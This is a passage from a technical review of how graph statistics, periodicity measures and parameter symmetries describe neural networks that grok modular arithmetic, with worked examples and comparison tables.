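L and C each reduce a whole network to one number, so they can stay the same while many weights change. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) also use one number for each point in training, but they calculate it from the distances between snapshots of the network. They treat the weights at each epoch as a graph and measure the distance between every pair of snapshots. Multidimensional scaling then assigns each snapshot a number so that the differences between these numbers match the distances as closely as possible.

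They tested this on an MLP with 64 hidden neurons and about 50,000 weights, trained on MNIST. The single number preserved the main features of training. It changed smoothly at low learning rates and irregularly at high ones, where learning failed.

It also preserved sensitivity to the starting weights. In earlier work on the same network, the team made copies whose initial weights differed by no more than 0.00000001, and at some learning rates the copies moved apart exponentially. The network reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest epochs at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly all the runs showed this sensitivity. That learning rate applies to plain gradient descent and isn't comparable with the 0.001 that Minegishi and colleagues used with AdamW. Still, this sensitivity is a good reason to repeat measurements of L and C from several random starts.

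The method measures how far a network has moved but, by design, not the topology of each snapshot. If weight decay halved every weight, the network would move a long way by this measure, but its path length L and clustering C could stay the same.

Moharil keeps more of the structure by turning each checkpoint of an MLP into a graph. The nodes are neurons and biases, each labelled with its layer, its type and its signed and unsigned strengths. A second neural network learns from the sequence of graphs. The strengths are standardized across each graph, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change them. Moharil chose a curved space partly because of small-world effects in other complex networks. The approach assumes that trained networks have the same structure, and it doesn't need to calculate path length or clustering.

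Node strength has a longer history in this field. Rocchetti reports that La Malfa and colleagues tracked connection weights, node strength and fluctuations within layers during training in a 2021 paper. In 2024 they added measures that depend on the input data, and found different patterns in convolutional networks, recurrent networks and autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input from a compressed version). Strength needs no threshold, so it reflects gradual changes that do not affect L and C until a weight crosses the cut-off. But it describes each neuron separately, so two networks with the same strengths can have different connections.

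### Results on path length and clustering compared

The table covers the main studies above and two from the previous section: the comparison by You and colleagues of an MLP before and after training, and the study by Chen and colleagues of a vision transformer on ImageNet. A dash marks missing information.

| Study | Graph type | Task | Direction of L | Direction of C | Null model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
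| Minegishi and colleagues, ordinary training | Relational | Modular addition | Rises, then settles | Falls, then settles | None reported |
| Minegishi and colleagues, edge-popup | Relational | Modular addition | Falls by 0.005 | Falls by 0.014, far less than the spread | None reported |
| You and colleagues, learned graph | Relational | CIFAR-10 | Moves towards best region | Moves towards best region | Simple random graphs |
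| Chen and colleagues, one training run | Image patches | ImageNet | Changes with accuracy | Changes with accuracy | — |
| Rocchetti | Influence | Completing a surname | Falls, inferred from closeness | — | None reported |
| Kang and colleagues | Pruned MLP | MNIST | — | — | — |
| *Node pruning reveals compact and optimal substructures within large networks* | Pruned reservoir | Five tasks | — | Largely unchanged | — |
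| Jiménez-González and colleagues | Weighted snapshots of an MLP | MNIST | — | — | — |
| Moharil | Layered, with bias nodes | Regression and classification | — | — | — |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Weighted, with node strengths | — | — | — | — |

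## Periodic weight patterns and how they are measured

We can derive from the modular addition task what to look for in periodic weights before examining a trained network, but not what average path length (L) or clustering coefficient (C) a good solution should have.

### Why waves solve modular addition

We can place the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that the number a is at the angle 2πa/p. Adding two numbers modulo p then means adding their angles, because a full turn leads back to the start. A network can represent each point on the circle by the cosine and sine of its angle. If it stores these values as weights for each input number, the weights form waves when we list them in order of input number. The numbers can also go around the circle k times, which puts a at the angle 2πka/p and gives waves of frequency k.

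In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this four-step solution in a one-layer transformer trained on addition mod 113.

1. The embedding turns a and b into cosines and sines at a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers compute the cosine and sine of the sum, following the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
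3. For each possible answer c, the output weights combine these into the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores over its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For a small example, take p = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and frequency 1. The correct answer is 2, because 3 + 6 = 9. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for a, and 0.623 and −0.782 for b. The identities give

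cosine of the sum = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.222

sine of the sum = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.975

This is the position of the number 2 on the circle. The scores for the seven possible answers are as follows.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |

The correct answer scores well above the others here, but the gap shrinks as p grows. For p = 67 and frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.996, so a small error in the weights could change the result. Adding frequencies helps because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. At frequency 8, the answers next to the correct one score only 0.73, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 25 places away. With frequencies 1 and 8 together, the correct answer scores 2 and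 the best wrong answer scores 1.73. With all 33 frequencies, the correct answer scores 33 and every other answer scores −0.5.

Several measurements indicate that the transformer works this way. Its embedding uses six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers make significant use of five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The combined output weights consist of cosines and sines at those five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a fitted sum of five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

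### A formula for the weights of an MLP

The identities require products of cosines and sines, but a neuron only adds up its weighted inputs before applying its activation function. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed that squaring the sum is enough, because (cos x + cos y)² contains the term 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). His network has one hidden layer and squares each neuron's sum instead of applying ReLU. A hidden neuron of frequency k has these weights:

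- from input a: cos(2πka/p + φ₁)
- from input b: cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)
- to output c: cos(2πkc/p + φ₃)

The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways. Gromov chooses φ₁ and φ₂ at random and sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Each neuron then adds a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) to the score for c, as in the transformer. Squaring also produces unwanted terms such as cos(x − y), but these keep random shifts that differ between neurons, so they largely cancel in a wide network.

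Gromov also trained networks of this kind and found weights close to the formula, even with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The difference between φ₃ and φ₁ + φ₂ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW. The trained phases weren't independent, so the unwanted terms cancelled better than they would with random phases.

The formula also works with ReLU but needs more neurons. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built networks directly from it for p = 97. Networks with 64 hidden neurons got 96% of answers right when the neurons squared their sums and 37% with ReLU. With 256 neurons, they got 100% right with squaring and 98% with ReLU.

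In the grokking network of Minegishi and colleagues, both inputs pass through the same weights, so if its neurons follow the formula, φ₁ and φ₂ must be equal and φ₃ must be twice that value.

The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its type. According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers learned three to eight frequencies, while MLPs with one hidden layer learned all of them. The review also cites a proof that this kind of solution maximizes the margin, which is the gap between the correct answer's score and the next-highest score. This may partly explain why training finds it.

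### Measures of periodicity

To measure periodicity, we first list the weights between the input numbers and one neuron, in numerical order of the inputs. Minegishi and colleagues get these weights by multiplying their first two weight matrices, which gives 67 values for each of the 48 neurons.

Most measures then use a discrete Fourier transform to find the strength of each frequency in the list of weights. For each frequency, we multiply the weights by a cosine and add up the products, then do the same with a sine. We square the two totals, add them, and take the square root. At whole-number positions, a cosine of frequency k equals one of frequency 67 − k, so every wave appears at two "conjugate" frequencies.

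Fourier entropy measures how widely a neuron's weights are spread over the frequencies. Minegishi and colleagues divide the strengths by their total to get shares pᵢ, and calculate

FE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A pure cosine has a share of one half at each of its two conjugate frequencies, so its entropy is −2 × ½ log ½ = log 2, or 0.69. If all 67 frequencies are equally strong, the entropy is log 67, or 4.20. A neuron with a single non-zero weight, which responds to only one number, has this flat spectrum.

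In the paper's definition, the sum runs over neurons, but it has to run over frequencies to measure what the paper describes. The definition also doesn't specify whether the shares come from the strengths or their squares. The choice doesn't matter for a pure cosine or a flat spectrum, but random weights should have an entropy of about 4.05 with plain strengths and 3.8 with squares. Nor does the definition specify whether to include frequency zero, which represents the average weight. If all 67 weights are equal, all the strength is at frequency zero and the entropy is 0, lower than for a perfect wave, even though the neuron can't distinguish any of the inputs. It is therefore safer to leave frequency zero out.

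The inverse participation ratio (IPR) comes from the physics of localization. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, use it to measure the periodicity of individual neurons. If sᵢ is the strength of frequency i, then

IPR = Σ sᵢ⁴ ÷ (Σ sᵢ²)².

Unlike entropy, the IPR rises as the weights become more periodic. It equals 1/m when m frequencies are equally strong, so its reciprocal is roughly the number of frequencies in use. A pure cosine has an IPR of 1 if we count each pair of conjugate frequencies once, and ½ if we count both. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives 1 for an exact cosine solution, which implies the first convention. The paper averages the IPR over the input and output weights of each neuron, then over all neurons.

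The periodicity score in Swaroop's study is the strength of the strongest nonzero frequency divided by the average strength of all nonzero frequencies. A pure cosine has the highest possible score, (p − 1)/2.

Autocorrelation compares the list of weights with a shifted copy of itself. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, calculate

Corr(d) = Σ x(l) · x(l − d),

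where x(l) is the weight at position l and d is the shift. Weights that move off one end of the list return at the other, and the result is normalized. For a pure cosine of frequency k, the autocorrelation is another cosine, cos(2πkd/p). With p = 7, frequency 1 and a shift of one place, it is again 0.623. For random weights, it is close to zero at every shift except d = 0. The autocorrelation contains exactly the same information as the squared strengths, since a Fourier transform turns either into the other. It gives a curve rather than a single number, which makes it easier to inspect by eye but harder to follow over thousands of epochs.

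The table compares the three single-number measures for 67 weights. It uses squared strengths for the entropy and counts each pair of conjugate frequencies once for the IPR. The values for random weights are approximate averages.

| Weights | Fourier entropy | IPR | Periodicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cosine | 0.69 | 1.00 | 33 |
| Square wave | 1.55 | 0.67 | 11.6 |
| Random | 3.8 | 0.06 | 2.3 |
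| Flat spectrum | 4.2 | 0.03 | 1 |

A square wave, which switches between two values, repeats as regularly as a cosine but scores as less periodic on all three measures. Its sharp steps add frequencies at odd multiples of the main one, and each measure counts these as spread. The periodicity score is the most sensitive to them because it doesn't square the strengths, so many weak frequencies can raise the average considerably.

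The values also depend on the modulus p. For p = 11, there are only five frequencies, so a pure cosine has a periodicity score of 5 and random weights have an average IPR of about 0.33. A cut-off chosen for one modulus may therefore be useless for another.

None of these measures uses the phases. If we kept every wave in Gromov's solution but chose φ₃ at random, the entropy, IPR, score and autocorrelation of every list of weights would stay the same, but the network would get hardly any answers right.

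The measures also ignore the overall size of the weights, so a neuron can look periodic while doing nothing. Swaroop trained networks whose neurons square their summed inputs, and about 47% of the neurons ended up with practically no weight. On average, 151 neurons passed his test for periodicity, and about 70 of those had practically no weight. Reporting the size of each neuron's weights with its periodicity avoids the problem.

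### Periodicity during grokking

In the grokking network of Minegishi and colleagues, Fourier entropy falls as the network generalizes. The weights into each neuron still look random at epoch 2,000 but form clear waves by epoch 30,000. In grokked tickets, the entropy falls much sooner and the waves are present by epoch 2,000. These tickets also generalize early, so low entropy still coincides with high test accuracy.

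The masks of the grokked tickets also have periodic patterns. Minegishi and colleagues found no such patterns in masks from random pruning or from three methods that prune before training. We would expect magnitude pruning of a wave to produce a periodic mask, because it removes the weights near the zero crossings and keeps those around the peaks and troughs. The mask then repeats twice in every cycle of the wave. A grokked ticket therefore starts training with a mask that contains information about the frequencies of the full network's weights, which may be why its weights become periodic so quickly.

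*Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports similar changes in the IPR. In a network with 5,000 hidden neurons trained to add four numbers mod 11, the average IPR rose throughout training, while test accuracy jumped after the usual delay. The same happened in a network with 500 hidden neurons that learned multiplication mod 97. The second result is more informative because random weights in that network would have an average IPR of only about 0.04.

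*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating model on modular addition, with pictures in place of numbers. The model grokked, and the study found that it also encoded its inputs as periodic features and combined them through the same trigonometric identities. The study reports the share of total power at each frequency instead of a summary such as entropy, which shows which frequencies a model uses as well as how many.

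### Square waves in ReLU networks

Swaroop studied networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, trained on addition mod 97. Most neurons' input weights switched between two values, with intermediate values only near sign changes. The output phases still followed φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ almost exactly.

The waves were not perfectly square. In an ideal square wave, the component at three times the main frequency is a third as strong as the main component, and the one at five times is a fifth as strong. In trained networks, these ratios rose with width but reached only about 0.22 and 0.07.

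ReLU networks may develop square input waves because they work better. In the ReLU networks that Swaroop built by formula, square input waves with cosine output waves were more accurate than cosines for both at every width he tested. With 64 neurons, the accuracy was 44% with square input waves and 37% with cosines. Cosines were more accurate when neurons squared their summed inputs. Networks trained with other activation functions did not develop square waves.

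The periodicity score separated the neurons into two groups. Most scored above 7.5, and Swaroop calls these structured. The remaining, unstructured neurons scored below 5, compared with 2–3 for random weights. Any cut-off between 6 and 9 gave nearly the same groups. Setting the outputs of the unstructured neurons to zero changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average over 15 runs. In three of these runs, the average score over all neurons was 14.4. A perfect square wave would score about 15.8, and the maximum for p = 97 is 48.

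### Whether the waves form before generalization

Gromov writes that periodic structure has not yet formed when a network first overfits its training data, but Swaroop concludes that much of the algorithm is already present at that point. They examined the weights differently, so their results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions.

Swaroop saved a copy of each network when training accuracy first reached 99%. Validation accuracy was then almost zero, worse than guessing. A plausible reason is that the answer in a missing cell of an addition table never appears elsewhere in its row or column, so a network that relies on similar training examples will tend to avoid that answer. In a smaller set of runs, no ReLU neuron in these copies passed the cut-off for periodicity. Their average score was 2.57, slightly above the average of about 2.4 expected for normally distributed random weights.

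He then read off each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, and built a new network with ideal waves in place of the learned weights. This network got 85% of the validation examples right. When he applied the same procedure to random weights, the resulting network got only about one in 97 right, so the procedure doesn't supply the solution by itself. The memorizing network must already have contained much of the information needed to generalize, but too faintly to show up in the periodicity score.

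However, the rebuilt network is much cleaner than the original, because all its waves have the same height and the irregular parts of the weights are gone. When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases, accuracy dropped from 85% to 55%. His result is good evidence that frequencies and phases begin to organize early, but not that the memorizing network's own answers depended on them.

Nanda and colleagues also found early progress, by measuring what their transformer computed rather than how periodic its weights were. They calculated the loss with only the five key frequencies kept ("restricted loss") and with only those five removed ("excluded loss"). Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy rose. They divide training into memorization, the formation of the periodic solution, and cleanup, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorized answers and test accuracy jumps.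 One limitation is that both measures require the key frequencies, which are easiest to identify after training.

Swaroop's experiments with false labels also show that a network can have many periodic neurons with the right phases and still fail on nearly all unseen examples. He replaced between 5% and 30% of the training labels with wrong ones. As the share increased, the average periodicity score fell gradually, but validation accuracy dropped from over 99.9% to 0.4%. Even at 30%, the neurons above the cut-off followed the phase rule, and a network rebuilt from the frequencies and phases of all the neurons reached 95.8% accuracy.

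### Grokking with non-periodic weights

Salah and Yevick report networks that grokked although some of their connections were not periodic. The weights from some hidden neurons to the outputs were close to a sine wave, but the weights from others had no harmonic pattern, for example with P = 27. Salah and Yevick describe this as an apparent contradiction of Gromov.

Neurons without periodic weights may contribute nothing, as in Swaroop's ReLU networks. Salah and Yevick noticed that weight decay eventually reduced some output weights to below 10⁻⁴¹ without affecting test accuracy, so their networks had connections they didn't need. But they don't report removing the neurons without periodic weights, which would have shown whether those neurons contributed anything.

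Neurons without periodic weights can also contribute to accuracy. When Swaroop kept only the periodic neurons, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 98.4% with the GELU activation function and from 99.4% to 95.6% with SiLU. Both functions are smooth relatives of ReLU.

Salah and Yevick also trained three-layer networks on moduli that aren't prime, and plotted the main directions of variation in the last layer's weights. For P = 20, the numbers formed five clusters of four in one plot and four clusters of five in another. Waves of frequency 4 and 5 explain these patterns. At frequency 4, the numbers 0, 5, 10 and 15 are at the same angle, so the 20 numbers occupy only five positions. At frequency 5, they occupy only four. Neither wave alone can solve the task, because the first gives the sum only up to a multiple of 5 and the second only up to a multiple of 4, but the two together determine it.

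They also use an entropy measure that is easy to confuse with Fourier entropy. It applies the formula −Σ w log w to the weights themselves, and as printed the formula doesn't work for negative weights. The measure ignores the order of the weights, so shuffling weights that form a perfect wave would not change it. In one of their networks, the entropy fell as training accuracy rose, increased as the network began to grok, and fell again after test accuracy peaked.

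### The same waves in different algorithms

Networks with periodic weights can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that changing the training settings can change which algorithm a network learns for modular addition. They call the method in Nanda and colleagues' transformer the Clock, and describe an alternative called the Pizza. Both place the input numbers on circles, so their embeddings can be equally periodic.

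The Clock adds the two angles. The Pizza instead averages the two points, which gives the midpoint between them. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of a + b. But the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, so the signal depends on the difference between the inputs and is weak when their points are almost opposite each other. For a = 3 and b = 6 with p = 7 and frequency k = 1, the distance is only 0.22. A network can compensate with other frequencies, for which the same two numbers are closer together.

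In Swaroop's networks with the tanh activation function, about 251 of the 256 neurons were structured, and the average periodicity score was 17.0, higher than with ReLU. These networks also generalized almost perfectly. Yet a network rebuilt from their frequencies and phases got fewer than 1% of the answers right, compared with 99.9% for one rebuilt from the ReLU networks. The output phases either matched the usual rule or differed from it by half a turn, so about half the rebuilt waves could be upside down. To identify the algorithm, we need at least the phases, and preferably also tests that remove or replace parts of the computation.

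### Tasks with a hidden cycle

For other tasks, the weights may look periodic only after the inputs are reordered. For example, Gromov's solution for a² + b² mod p uses waves in a² rather than in a. These weights may look irregular when listed in order of a, although they follow a simple rule.

Multiplication modulo a prime also has a cycle. With p = 7, the powers of 3 go through all the non-zero numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before returning to 1. The position of a number in this list, counting from 0, is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 3 by 6, we add their positions, 1 and 3, to get position 4, which holds the number 4, and 18 mod 7 is indeed 4. Multiplying non-zero numbers is therefore equivalent to adding positions on a cycle of length p − 1. Zero has to be handled separately.

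*Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses this reordering to derive a solution for multiplication. The weights of its trained networks are periodic when the inputs are in the new order, but look much less periodic in the ordinary order. For example, a cosine of frequency 1 over the six reordered numbers has an IPR of 1. In the ordinary order, with a weight of zero for the number 0, its power is split 10%, 24% and 66% among the three frequencies, and its IPR falls to 0.5.

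Earlier studies found that networks trained on multiplication used nearly all frequencies, and concluded that their algorithm was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this dense spectrum to the use of a Fourier transform designed for addition. With the transform for multiplication, the embedding of the paper's transformer becomes sparse and the neurons form clear groups by frequency. High Fourier entropy can therefore mean that the weights have no simple pattern, or only that the researcher listed the inputs in the wrong order.

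### Tasks without a cycle

For many tasks, no order of the inputs produces a cycle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied how networks learn various group operations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Tasks such as combining permutations need something more general. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* summarizes the more general approach, which represents each element by a matrix and combines elements by multiplying their matrices. Rotations of a circle are a special case. A measure of structure for such tasks would have to look for these matrices rather than waves.

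Tasks outside algebra often have no structure to predict. Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, trained an MLP with four hidden layers to sort 8 × 8 grids of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, into four energy ranges. These ranges have an order but don't wrap around. The network grokked between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, and its test accuracy eventually reached about 83%.

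Hutchison and Yevick report that the network grew sparser there, with many neurons becoming inactive and many weights approaching zero, especially in the later layers. They don't report periodicity, but their study doesn't rule it out because they did not measure Fourier entropy or a similar quantity. Still, the way they generated the grids gives no reason to expect a wave across the four classes, and grokking there evidently coincided with another kind of change.

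Minegishi and colleagues likewise report Fourier entropy only for modular addition, although they also studied grokking in other tasks. In sparse parity, for instance, we could not infer anything about the solution from a low Fourier entropy, because the input bits have no natural order and renumbering them would change the entropy without changing the network.

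## What moves the measures when the learned function stays the same

A change in average path length (L) or clustering (C) shows that a network has learned something different only if networks that compute the same function have the same L and C. We can test whether they do without training anything, by changing a network's weights in ways known to leave all its outputs the same. These changes are called parameter symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them for the common types of network.

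The counterexamples below follow exactly from the symmetries and from small sets of invented weights, not from experiments. Most reuse the three-layer example with neurons A1 to C3 and a threshold of 0.5. Its layered graph has eight edges and an L of 2.83, and its relational graph is the chain 1–3–2, with an L of 1.33 and a C of 0.

### Derivation: reordering hidden neurons

Suppose we swap B1 and B2, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. Each neuron in layer C still adds up the same products in a different order, so the outputs stay the same. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that this works because the network applies the same activation function to every neuron separately. The choice of activation function doesn't matter.

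In the layered graph, the swap only exchanges the names of two nodes, so L and every other statistic stay the same. The relational graph changes because it combines A1, B1 and C1 into one node, and the swap gives the name B1 to a different neuron.

| Pair of nodes | A to B, both directions | B to C, both directions | Edge value | Edge before the swap? | Edge after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.86 | no | yes |
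| 1 and 3 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 | 1.12 | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.0 = 0.3 | 0.58 | yes | yes |

The chain has become a triangle, so L falls from 1.33 to 1 and C rises from 0 to 1, its largest possible change. Layer B has six possible orders, and all but the original give a triangle.

Reordering neurons should have a smaller effect in a large network, because each edge pools many weights and L and C average over many nodes. Neurons keep their places during training, so reordering can't explain why L changes within a single run, but it matters more when we compare different networks.

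The freedom to reorder hidden neurons also limits what the relational graph of a plain MLP can show. If the starting weights in a layer all come from the same distribution, and the optimizer treats all neurons alike, then training was equally likely to produce the same network with its hidden neurons in any other order. The graph we extract is therefore a random draw from the graphs these orders would give. Any systematic part of the shift that You et al. found after training must come from something that reordering preserves, such as a few neurons with unusually large weights.

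### Derivation: rescaling a ReLU neuron

Neuron B2 receives weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and sends out weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7. If we multiply the incoming weights (and the bias, if there is one) by 4, the neuron's output becomes four times as large, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. If we also divide the outgoing weights by 4, layer C receives the same signals as before. Any positive factor works. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this rescaling fails for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, whose outputs do not scale with their inputs.

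The incoming weights are now 3.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the outgoing ones are 0.025, 0.225 and 0.175. In the layered graph, B2 gains an edge to A2 but loses its edges to C2 and C3. The graph splits into three pieces, and 23 of its 36 node pairs have no route between them. Averaged over the remaining pairs, L falls from 2.83 to 1.54. In the relational graph, the edge value for nodes 1 and 2 rises from 0.20 to 2.40, which completes the triangle, so C again goes from 0 to 1.

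Keeping a fixed share of the weights doesn't solve the problem. If we keep the four largest weights in each matrix, the original network retains both of B2's strong outgoing connections, while the rescaled one loses all three of B2's outgoing connections, so B2 can no longer affect layer C. The two networks computed the same function before pruning but not after it, so a mask from magnitude pruning also depends on more than the function.

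Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* when they trained networks to score well on a different graph measure. A network could improve its score by rescaling neurons, without becoming more modular. They prevented this by rescaling every hidden neuron after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias added up to 2. Both versions of B2 would then have incoming weights of 1.36, 0.34 and 0.17, and their outgoing weights would also match. The same step would work before calculating L or C.

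Some other measures need no such correction. The sum over signed routes that Sharma and colleagues use stays the same because it multiplies the weights along each route. For the route from A1 through B2 to C2, 0.8 × 0.9 and 3.2 × 0.225 both equal 0.72. Graphs built from correlated activations don't change either, since multiplying a neuron's output by a positive number leaves its correlation with other neurons the same.

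### Derivation: duplicate neurons

We can also replace B2 with two copies, each with half its outgoing weights (0.05, 0.45 and 0.35). Together the copies send the same signals as B2 did, but all of these weights are below the threshold, so C2 loses its only edge in the layered graph. The number of nodes also rises from nine to ten.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists duplication among the changes that leave the learned function the same in networks with one hidden layer. It also lists adding a group of neurons whose effects on the output cancel. These neurons could have large weights and many edges without changing the output.

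A network's hidden activity can be described by how similar its responses to different inputs are. Two ReLU networks can compute exactly the same function and yet have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity. The range of possible patterns grows as the network gets wider, until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. Switching from weights to activations therefore deals with rescaling, but measures can still differ between networks that compute the same function.

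### Derivation: two layers with nothing nonlinear between them

The grokking network of Minegishi and colleagues allows a much larger change. Its first matrix, W_emb, turns each input number into 500 values, and its second, W_in, feeds these into the 48 ReLU neurons. There is no activation function between the two, so the ReLU neurons depend only on the product W_emb W_in. For any invertible 500 × 500 matrix R,

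(W_emb R)(R⁻¹ W_in) = W_emb W_in.

For any invertible matrix R, we can therefore replace W_emb with W_emb R, and W_in with R⁻¹ W_in, without changing the input to any ReLU neuron. The two matrices together contain 57,500 weights, but their product has only 67 × 48 = 3,216 entries. The function depends on the two matrices only through this product, so their weights can change without affecting the function as long as the product stays the same. The same argument applies to W_out and W_unemb, which also have no nonlinearity between them.

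A small example shows how much a graph can change. If both matrices are the 3 × 3 identity matrix, each input goes to one embedding channel, and each channel goes to one neuron. Let R be the matrix with 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else, which is its own inverse. Both matrices then become R, and their product stays the same.

With a threshold of 0.5, the layered graph originally has six edges, in three separate chains. Afterwards it has the twelve edges that were missing before and none of the original six. The relational graph goes from three isolated nodes to a complete graph, with L and C both equal to 1.

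The periodicity measures are unaffected, because Minegishi and colleagues calculated Fourier entropy from the product W_emb W_in. But their L and C describe the whole pruned network, including the 500 channels whose values are partly arbitrary. The simplest fix would be to multiply adjacent linear matrices before building the graph. The network would then have 67 inputs, 48 ReLU neurons and 67 outputs, and the 500-channel layer would no longer dominate the averages.

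In a transformer, the weights of every attention head can also change without changing what the head computes. Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying a head's query matrix by the inverse of any invertible matrix, and its key matrix by the transpose of that same invertible matrix, leaves the attention pattern unchanged. The matrices that carry the head's output can be changed in a similar way. These changes would alter a graph built from single entries of the matrices, but they don't alter Rocchetti's influence graph, because it compares the outputs of whole heads.

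Merging the linear layers and fixing the scale of each neuron removes much of the freedom to change the weights without changing the function. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no symmetries other than reordering and rescaling, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on at the same boundary. However, the proof concerns networks that agree on every possible input. A modular addition network only receives pairs of whole numbers, and networks with very different weights can agree on all of those. For example, one network might use periodic weights and another a memorized table of the answers.

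### Derivation: relabelling the inputs

The graph can also stay the same while the function changes. Suppose a network has learned addition mod 67, and we randomly reassign its input weights among the numbers, so that the weights for 12 now belong to 50, for instance. In the layered graph, this only relabels the input nodes, so path length, degrees, spectral gaps and every other statistic that ignores labels stay exactly the same. But the network now adds the wrong numbers, and with a typical relabelling it would get only about one answer in 67 right.

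Relabelling also destroys most periodic patterns. With p = 7, a cosine of frequency 1 has an inverse participation ratio (IPR) of 1. Swapping the weights for inputs 1 and 3 splits its power 14%, 72% and 14% among the three frequencies, and the IPR falls to 0.56. With p = 67, a random relabelling would usually reduce the IPR to about 0.06, the value for random weights. Multiplying every input by the same non-zero number and adding a constant, both modulo 67, leaves the IPR unchanged because it turns one cosine into another, but only 4,422 of the roughly 4 × 10⁹⁴ possible relabellings have this form.

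Therefore, no statistic of the layered graph can identify a periodic solution. Relabeling the inputs can change the relational graph, but only because that graph matches input numbers with hidden channels in an arbitrary order.

| Change to the weights | Function | Layered graph statistics | Relational graph statistics | Periodicity of W_emb W_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden neurons | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
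| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Inserting R and R⁻¹ between linear layers | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Relabelling the inputs | Different | Same | Can change | Usually lost |

### Shuffled weights as a null model

These derivations show what could change L and C, but we need a null model to find out what did change them in a particular network. The usual one is a shuffle like the one proposed above for the grokking run, which moves all the entries of each weight matrix, including the zeros, to random positions within that matrix.

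Repeating the shuffle many times shows where the real network's measure falls among those of the shuffled networks. If the real network were no different from 320 shuffled ones, its measure would be lower than all of theirs about once in 321 tries.

Shuffling the weights breaks the learned function and shows whether the arrangement of the weights affects the measure. Because the symmetries (reordering, rescaling and inserting R) keep the function, they show whether the measure depends on anything besides the function. A measure used as evidence of what a network has learned should differ from its value in the shuffles and stay about the same under the symmetries.

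The shuffle also has to change whatever the measure depends on. For example, if every non-zero weight counts as an edge, shuffling only the non-zero weights and leaving the zeros in place would not change the unweighted L and C, so it could not test either.

Ordinary shuffles don't preserve each neuron's degree, so they can't rule out an effect of hubs. We can control for hubs by swapping edges in pairs within each layer, which keeps every neuron's degree. For example, A1–B1 and A2–B2 become A1–B2 and A2–B1.

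### Clusterability compared with 320 shuffles

The most thorough use of shuffling in these studies concerns clusterability. This is how well a network divides into groups of neurons that are strongly connected within each group and weakly connected between groups. It is unrelated to the clustering coefficient, despite the similar name.

The measure is the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group, we divide the total weight of the edges that leave it by the group's volume, which is the sum of its neurons' strengths. The n-cut is the sum of these ratios. For example, we can split the three-layer example into one group with A1, A2, B1 and C1 and another with the remaining five neurons. The edges between the groups have a total weight of 2.7, and the volumes are 7.3 and 9.1, so the n-cut is 2.7/7.3 + 2.7/9.1 = 0.67. Rescaling B2 by a factor of 4 would raise the n-cut for the same two groups to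 1.10.

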